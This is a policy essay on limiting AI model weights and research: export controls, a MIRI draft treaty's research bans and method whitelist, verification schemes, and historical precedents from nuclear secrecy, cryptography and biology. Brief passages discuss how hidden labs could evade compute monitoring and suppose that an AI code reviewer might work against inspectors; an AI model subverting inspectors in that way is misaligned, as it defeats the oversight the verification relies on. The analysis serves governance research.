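Governments can already restrict weights through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The United States came close to doing this in 2025.

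The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned AI chips, but it also introduced the first licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. The bureau was worried about theft, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

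The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. That is a hundred times the MIRI limit. Under a licence exception, American companies could send the weights of such models to companies based in 18 friendly places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. For other destinations, officials would refuse a licence by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology.

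The bureau exempted open-weight models, saying this was its general practice. As a result, an American company with a large enough closed model would have needed a licence to send the weights to a single data centre in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone in Brazil to download. The bureau also placed no new restrictions on API access, so foreign customers could have kept using closed models that way.

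Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. The requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal paperwork took much longer. A final rule reached the White House for review only in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), and the Commerce Department's published plans referred to rescinding "portions" of the original.

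In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to closed models, which the Diffusion Rule had not done. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review reports that Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The department never published the order in the Federal Register, the official journal for government rules.

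Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Lawfare, September 2026).

Before publication, the developer is the most obvious point of control, because one company holds the weights and officials know where to find it. They can require it to get a licence before it sends the weights abroad, or set security standards for the servers that store them. The June letter shows how quickly they can also cut off access to a closed model. Requiring a licence to publish would go further, and the Diffusion Rule did not do that.

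A licence to publish would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts are wary of requiring government permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The constitutional problem probably favours limits that leave officials little discretion, because a judge can check a FLOP count or a published test score more easily than an official's opinion that a model is too dangerous.

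China may be building a similar power. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that raised fears about the future supply of Chinese open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that China could cut off that supply, though it has not done so.

Once a model's weights are published, requiring a licence for them achieves very little, because nobody can recall the copies. But people still need chips to run a large model or train it further, and officials can restrict access to chips. On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it also warned companies about letting others use American AI chips to train or run Chinese models. The MIRI draft's limit on further training also relies on restricting chips.

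Export controls on advanced chips work best against large models that need a data centre. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of open models on ordinary home computers. These controls would not affect those users, because they already have the hardware they need.

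## How would limits on publishing algorithms work?

Controls on chips do little to contain a better training method once someone has published it, because every reader can use it to get more out of the chips they already have. To address this, Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts the research itself, including its publication, and Article IV has inspectors reject any large training run that uses a method that isn't on an approved list.

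### Why limit research as well as computation?

Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose restricting research, which they write is normally a bad idea. AI improves through more computation and through better methods, so an agreement that limited only computation would still allow progress through better methods. Finke makes the same point and adds that better training data is another source of progress.

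If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, cutting the computation needed to train a model to a third each year, a model that takes a cluster of 16 H100 chips to train today will take about five next year and one in two and a half years. Inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

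They also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump could come with little warning. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need so little computation that the limits would hardly affect it.

Much of this research takes few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing the original researchers used. (Barnett also worked on the MIRI draft.) About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹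 FLOP, or 1/250 of the draft's monitoring threshold.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that closed laboratories kept secret. The amount of compute needed is also growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cluster of that size is much easier to detect. But researchers who were short of chips would presumably design experiments that need less compute.

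A more basic doubt about the argument is that a better method may be worth much less when nobody can train a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the progress in methods between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Both help more in larger training runs. If that is right, a cap on computation would by itself slow progress in methods, and the threefold yearly figure is too high for a world with a treaty.

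But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were doing large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and suggests that under a long limit on computation, developers might find methods that suit small runs. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, and the paper leaves testing that assumption to future work.

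DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of progress under a shortage of chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's number. Even if it is accurate, V3 took about three times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow, so it is weak evidence about research under a cap that strict.

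The case for restricting research therefore depends a lot on how long the halt is meant to last. If a cap slowed progress so much that the computation needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the reduction would hardly matter over two years, but over ten years it would reach a factor of nearly 60. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

### What Article VIII covers

The article restricts four kinds of research:

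- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation it takes;
- ways of training a model across scattered computers that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

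The last three mainly protect inspectors' ability to find cheaters. If a developer could train one model across a hundred sites with ten chips each, inspectors who monitored only large clusters would miss the training run. A data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same work, which would make it easier to hide.

Paragraph 2 exempts research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The draft says states should encourage this work.

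Under paragraph 3, the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and let the division review it. Governments must stop prohibited research. The article has no criteria for deciding which class a project belongs in.

Paragraph 4 extends the ban to helping with prohibited research. A state may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish such research, supply controlled tools or chips for it, or arrange collaborations on it. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three states would be responsible for stopping the work.

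Paragraph 4 applies only to prohibited research, and the draft has no rule about publishing controlled research. It seems that people could still legally teach methods that were public before the agreement, because the article restricts improvements, but no clause confirms this.

Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty is broader than the MIRI draft. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A technique that made an existing chatbot cheaper to run would be restricted research under Article VIII, but apparently not under the text of the MIRI draft.

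Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the prohibition would need to cover *all* research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including methods used when a finished model runs. A Research Controls division that followed the notes would restrict far more than the words "significantly" and "dramatically" suggest.

### The whitelist of approved methods

A ban on publication cannot stop people who work in secret, so Article IV also limits what they could do with their results. In any training run above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. The draft defines training methods broadly, to include network designs, optimisers (the rules for adjusting a model's parameters), ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. The definition excludes prompting because it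 leaves the parameters unchanged.

Inspectors would have to approve each such run, and they could refuse if they found an unlisted technique in the code. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

A whitelist of approved methods puts the burden on the developer, because nobody can use a new method in a large training run until officials approve it. Under a list of banned methods, people could use a new idea until officials banned it. A secret laboratory might still invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it could not scale the method up in the big monitored data centres.

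The whitelist does not apply below 10²² FLOP, so a method that needed a tenth of the computation would let a developer match the results of an older 10²³ FLOP run without telling anyone. The whitelist works only while small runs stay harmless, which is one more reason the draft is also meant to stop research into such methods.

### One paper, from draft to decision

Suppose two computer scientists in Canada, a member state without a seat on the Executive Council, invent a new optimiser and write a paper about it. They use it to train a small language model on eight H100s in a day and a half, with about 10²¹ FLOP. The model performs as well as one trained by the usual method with five times as much computation. Their cluster is too small to need monitoring and their run is too small to report, so they have broken no training limit.

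The two researchers first deal with Canadian officials. Article IX requires each member to have an agency that knows the researchers working near restricted topics and explains the rules to them. The agency must also have a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and it shares these reports with the Research Controls division. If the agency thinks the two researchers knowingly did prohibited work, it can penalise them.

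The division, where Canada and every other member have a representative, then decides whether the optimiser would "dramatically reduce" the computation that general-purpose AI needs. The draft sets no deadline for this decision. A fivefold saving is worth about a year and a half of progress at the historical rate, so the optimiser probably would meet that standard. But the researchers have shown the saving only for a small model, and many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing this one at scale would require the kind of large experiment that the agreement is meant to prevent.

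If the division classifies the work as unrestricted, the researchers can publish. If it classifies the work as controlled, Canada must monitor it, but a rule on publication still has to be written. If it classifies the work as prohibited, Canada must stop the project and block the paper's publication, and no other member may publish the paper or let anyone teach the method.

The United States or China can veto the ruling, but the draft does not specify what status the paper would then have. The researchers can ask the division to move the boundary, and Canada can take its complaint to the Executive Council, where the same two governments decide. There is no court or independent panel to appeal to.

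If the paper is published, the technical body must still decide whether to add the optimiser to the whitelist. Nobody may use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until it is added, but anyone may use it in smaller runs, making them about five times as productive. The Director-General could respond by using the emergency power to lower the monitoring threshold to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### How governments would check

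*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking that countries comply with limits like these. Scher expects some of them to turn out to be undesirable.

| What the checks target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, review of research plans, review before publication |
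| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and data, and on what people use models for |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or shared; securing algorithms and data |

Organisations and researchers likely to do restricted work, such as today's AI companies, would send their results to the verification authorities before publication. The authorities would check for prohibited research, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. Computer scientists often post code online as they work, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop, because reviewing a paper would be of little use if its code was already public.

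But researchers already know the method by the time they have written a paper, so Scher also suggests that they register their plans before they start. This would mostly prevent accidents, and it would make it harder for a cheater to claim ignorance later. But people are bad at predicting where research will lead. The Canadian researchers might have registered a plan to study why training sometimes becomes unstable, and found their optimiser while doing that work.

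Scher ranks code review by AI first among the twelve checks on declared organisations, and review before publication eighth. An AI system would read all of an organisation's research and production code, and possibly its experiment logs and internal documents. It would report only apparent violations, such as a novel training algorithm, so that foreign inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that all the code went through the review. They would also need to trust the AI system, which might be tricked, be incompetent or work against them.

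None of these measures would reach a laboratory that the authorities don't know about. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI also acknowledges that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which is why the draft relies mainly on controlling chips. Hidden researchers could not test their ideas at scale unless they also had a large hidden data centre.

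Scher expects the law itself to deter much of the restricted research, because most people and companies avoid serious crimes and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

If progress slowed in proportion to effort, even the 10% figure would mean that the computation needed for a given capability would take 25 years to fall sixteenfold, instead of two and a half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work and the most determined ones would be most likely to continue.

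AI systems could also undo much of the effect of these limits. Companies are already automating their own research, and Scher thinks AI may do a large share of this work, or all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Governments can deter scientists by threatening them with prison or the loss of their pay and careers, but those threats wouldn't work on a model running on hidden chips. If AI could do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a capable enough model, which anyone could download if a developer had published its weights.

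### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The MIRI draft assumes that publishing a better training method does harm. Researchers debated whether publication does harm in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was pointless. Critics of OpenAI borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where people who find a flaw normally publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it.

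Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether that reasoning holds for AI. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps those skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. For defenders, it matters whether a defence exists and how much it costs to put in place.

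Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers, since a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Publication is much less useful for defense in other fields. Learning how to build a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often exploit social habits like this one. They tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

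That argument fits today's cyber risks less well. People can fix the software flaws that a model finds, and defenders can run the same model before attackers do, but they have to be quick. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that attackers can sometimes turn defensive knowledge to their own use. This happened when GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from the developers' own fixes.

A cheaper training method is more like the centrifuge. It offers no defence against the models trained with it, and it helps anyone who trains a model for any purpose, including a hospital that wants a better diagnostic tool. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left such benefits out of their framework, and they warn that it should be only one input to a decision about publishing.

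The framework applies least well to superintelligence. It is about people who intend harm, though an appendix suggests extending it to careless users. In the MIRI team's scenario, the danger comes from the leading laboratories, which mostly mean well. Keeping a paper from them would achieve little, because they are also the most likely to discover the method themselves. It would hold back those in the middle, such as smaller companies, academics and developers in countries that are behind. A limit on publication alone would therefore slow diffusion much more than it slowed the leading laboratories. To slow those laboratories, an agreement would need the ban on the research itself, the whitelist and the cap on training.

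Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is their answer to the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A treaty would turn that field-wide decision into a rule, at least for researchers in member states.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint is that nobody can tell where the boundary between restricted and exempt research lies. If the Canadian researchers had tested their optimiser only on a model for analysing X-rays, their paper would look like exempt medical research. But the optimiser might work just as well for language models, and any competent reader would try it on them.

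Scher and colleagues reply that the Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and adjust the definitions as the field changed, much as an American agency rules on what counts as a nuclear secret. They hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within it. Quick rulings would help researchers who ask for them, but someone who has to ask before every project may choose another subject, and the exempt research would suffer. Scher's later paper on verification leaves open which research to restrict.

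Safety researchers also have reason to worry, because many ways of making a model safer are training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers the raters prefer. This makes models less likely to help with crimes and also far more useful. If someone invented this method during the halt, the division could reasonably classify it as restricted.

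Proponents answer that the halt exists to give safety research time to catch up, and that Article VIII restricts only work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Article IV lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. It would be wise to add one, both for the researchers' sake and because it could make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI while each watches the other for a secret breakout. In the paper's example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if both also do matching safety research that the other can verify. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

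Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness gives the public some view of laboratories' research, which people need to hold the laboratories to account. Scher and colleagues would rely on resident auditors and protected whistleblowers, and would let the Director-General publish detailed test results when this might reduce the risk of extinction. They also argue that the present course is worse for accountability, since it could leave a handful of people at a private company in control of superintelligence.

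An auditor inside a company would learn more than someone who reads its papers. But the public would have to trust the auditor and could not check whether the division was right to suppress a paper, because the evidence would be in that paper. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

In the United States, the constitutional objection to licensing the release of weights also applies to restricting the publication of research. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, though not model weights. They call the classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before it was published. On this view, a ban on publishing a training method would be harder to defend than a ban on publishing weights.

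Scher and colleagues cite the American law that makes nuclear weapons information secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out, but they note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They suggest that governments could begin with research funding and publication. Funding is easier to control, because a government has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants than to forbid publication. Such conditions would bind many university researchers, but not companies that pay for their own research.

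## What happened when states tried to keep research from spreading?

The nearest precedent for Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which restricts AI research and its publication, is the American law on nuclear secrets. That law has lasted eighty years, and nuclear weapons have spread fairly slowly in that time, though perhaps partly because plutonium is very hard to make. American controls on cryptography, which requires no scarce material, did much worse. Two more precedents come from biology. One is the Asilomar guidelines of 1975, in which scientists limited their own experiments, and the other is the dispute of 2011–2012 over two bird flu papers.

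### Nuclear secrets

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a class of information called Restricted Data. It covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material to generate power. A new Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged harmless. Anyone who disclosed the rest in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress removed that penalty in 1969, according to GovInfo.

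The law applied even to designs that private citizens worked out on their own. The act also required anyone who made an invention useful for atomic weapons to send the commission a full description, normally within 60 days, unless they applied for a patent in that time. The MIRI draft's channel for reporting accidental discoveries would serve a similar purpose.

Besides secrecy, the same act created another barrier by making the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it.

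The most damaging leak happened before Congress passed the act. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Ord (2022) calls Soviet spying on the American and British programmes a dramatic success, but it seems to have saved surprisingly little time. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov puts the saving at one or two years at most, because Soviet workers still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. Flerov had reason to play down the spies' help, but the Federation of American Scientists also reports estimates of about two years.

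The basic design was also fairly easy to reinvent. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, in which two or three physicists new to the subject tried to design a bomb from public literature. They needed security clearances because their own ideas counted as Restricted Data. According to the National Security Archive, they produced a credible design in three years. But the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a working device.

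Secrecy could also hurt the country that imposed it. The United States kept its research on controlled fusion classified until it presented the work at a conference in Geneva, alongside similar work from Britain and the Soviet Union. A physicist who had been at Los Alamos recalls in Inference that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them".

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the law on Restricted Data, by then part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The government did not need to prove otherwise. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explained that the government's theory required no leak and no earlier act of classification. The article only had to contain Restricted Data, and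 the publisher had to know enough about the likely harm.

Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He mentioned French physicists of the late 1930s who had overlooked a step in the theory of the chain reaction that now seems elementary, an oversight that nobody noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

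Restricting a piece of knowledge can be worthwhile even if that knowledge would save a rival only a year or two, provided the restriction works. This is a better argument for secrecy than the claim that one article can arm a country.

Secrecy had already failed in part before the June ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Officials had declassified two reports on the bomb by mistake and left them on open library shelves at Los Alamos for several years. The government admitted that one of them contained all three concepts it was trying to protect. Judge Warren kept the ban on publication anyway, because he did not think an official mistake had put the reports in the public domain and could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

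The lawsuit encouraged people to look for the secret. The magazine's editor told MPR (1979) that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and listed published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen that revealed the secret. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*.

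There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. That fits Warren's remarks about industry better than his fears about publication.

### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep messages private. When university researchers took it up, American officials had two laws they could use against them.

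The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. More than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the office issued one to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied to patent a cipher device. It withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. The act works through patent applications, so it does little to stop someone who only wants to publish.

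Until late 1996, the State Department listed encryption software as a munition under export law, so American companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. They could get one easily only if the software used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one by trial and error in about eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

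The controls did restrict products. For years, American companies sold weak encryption to most foreign customers. Many websites still supported the weak encryption long after the law had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use it.

But the controls did little to stop knowledge from spreading. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program based on it, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. During that time, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because officials did not apply the rules to books. The State Department had already allowed the export of the textbook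 *Applied Cryptography*, but not of a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, since programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew this opinion later that year so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, though it said judges should also consider what the code can do.

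President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in November 1996, and his administration dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000. By then foreign companies offered strong encryption, and the limits were mainly hurting American companies.

### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new way of joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with guidelines. Researchers could do low-risk experiments with ordinary precautions, but riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. Researchers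 were to put off the most dangerous experiments.

These guidelines had no legal force. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made its own version a condition of its grants. Neither version restricted what scientists could publish.

Most researchers complied with the NIH guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco destroyed its results after realising that it had used genetic material the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared. The guidelines could not stop the Soviet Union from secretly using the same techniques to develop biological weapons.

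Asilomar supports Scher and colleagues' suggestion that governments begin with conditions on research funding. It is weaker evidence on whether scientists would accept the rest of Article VIII, because the biologists paused only some experiments, only for months, and on terms they set themselves. The MIRI draft would stop a whole line of work, perhaps for decades, including at companies that have spent billions of dollars on it.

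### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone to comply. The researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

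An incomplete version would have left out details that health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to recognise dangerous changes in the virus, and nobody had a workable system for sending those details only to the right people. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

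Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to *Science* in Washington would be an export of controlled technology, so he still needed a licence under European Union law. He applied under protest and received one in April. Both papers appeared in full within two months.

A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence. An appeal court set aside the ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the main legal question is still open. The case shows that an export law can delay a scientific paper bound for a foreign journal. But the government had to consider only one manuscript, by a known author, and it eventually gave permission.

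### The exemption in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Fouchier's lawyers relied on an exemption that also appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral regime for controlling exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. They agree on lists of items to control, and each member applies the lists through its own laws.

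Wassenaar's controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain, meaning information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Copyright alone does not take information out of the public domain. The controls also exempt basic scientific research, which the regime defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose. The minimum information needed for a patent application is also exempt.

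The Dutch court held that neither the public-domain exemption nor the one for basic research covered the bird flu paper. Fouchier had used known methods but combined them in a new way, and the work had a practical aim. Many virologists objected to this narrow reading of the exemptions. American export rules are looser, since they generally exclude research that scientists intend to publish.

A treaty on AI publication could not keep these exemptions. Under Wassenaar, a company may need a licence to send a controlled method to one foreign customer, but the control no longer applies once the company publishes the method. Article VIII is meant to prevent such publication. The exemption for basic research would also cover some of the work that worries Scher and colleagues most, such as a theoretical study of why one network design learns faster than another.

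Wassenaar also covers only exports. A treaty on publication would have to cover domestic publication too, such as a researcher in Beijing posting a paper on a Chinese server for Chinese readers. Negotiators could keep a smaller exemption for methods that were already public when the treaty was signed, so that governments would not have to try, hopelessly, to suppress textbooks. They would need to establish carefully when each method became public, because researchers who expected the treaty would have a strong reason to publish before it was signed.

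### What domestic and human rights law would allow

The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the Constitution prevails over international agreements, so an American president could not avoid the First Amendment by signing a treaty.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), an earlier version of Mark and Scher's paper, considers how courts would treat AI research classification and a licence for open release. MIRI, whose staff supervised the work, presents it as a starting point for lawyers. To stop someone from publishing, the government would probably have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to nuclear explosions, but nothing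 comparable exists for superintelligence. The *Progressive* ruling is also a weak precedent, because it came from a single district court and the government dropped the case before an appeal court could decide it.

A licensing requirement for releasing models might hold up better in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats it as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, courts can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. The paper also draws on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. That reasoning applies much better to a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons than to one that might contribute to a loss of control years later. A treaty against misuse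 would therefore be easier to defend under American law than one against superintelligence.

As written, the MIRI draft would fail at least one of these conditions, because it gives researchers no court to appeal to. An American court would almost certainly want to review the decision itself, and it might need to see the secret evidence to do so.

According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, no federal agency has clear authority to restrict open weights or classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it. A new rule could then need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. These steps could take up to eight months, longer than open models currently take to catch up with closed ones on most measures. An agency could skip the comment period for rules on military or foreign affairs, and a rule that carries out a treaty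 might well qualify.

In other countries, human rights law limits what governments can restrict, though it is generally more flexible. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. States may restrict this freedom by law when necessary for purposes such as national security and public health. A government would need to explain why a narrower measure would not work, which would be easier for a ban on publishing an unpatched software flaw than for a ban on publishing every improvement in training.

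Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific progress and commits states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. States may limit these rights only by law and only to promote the general welfare. Preventing human extinction would clearly meet the welfare condition if the government could show that the danger was real. Article VIII's exemption for medical and other applied research would help, because it preserves many of the benefits.

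The United States has ratified only the first covenant, and China has ratified only the second. Neither covenant has a court that could force either government to publish a paper.

### How AI compares

| | Physical bottleneck | Who already knew | How easily others could rediscover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Cleared staff, allied scientists and Soviet intelligence | A basic design took a few physicists three years |
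| Cryptography, 1990s | None | Anyone with a textbook | No need, since the methods were public |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | A biology laboratory | Most of a small field | No need, since the basic methods were public |
| H5N1, 2011 | A high-containment laboratory and virus samples | Two teams, reviewers and some colleagues | Two teams had reached similar results separately |
| New AI training methods | Many chips for large runs, few for most first experiments | The inventors, and often colleagues who later change jobs | Often within months for a well-funded laboratory |

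Large AI models are most like nuclear weapons because they require a lot of specialized hardware. A country that learns a secret training method still needs thousands of advanced chips to build a frontier model with it, just as the Soviet Union needed reactors to build a bomb. AI research is most like cryptography because it can be done with little hardware. For example, the secret training method may have come from an experiment on eight chips.

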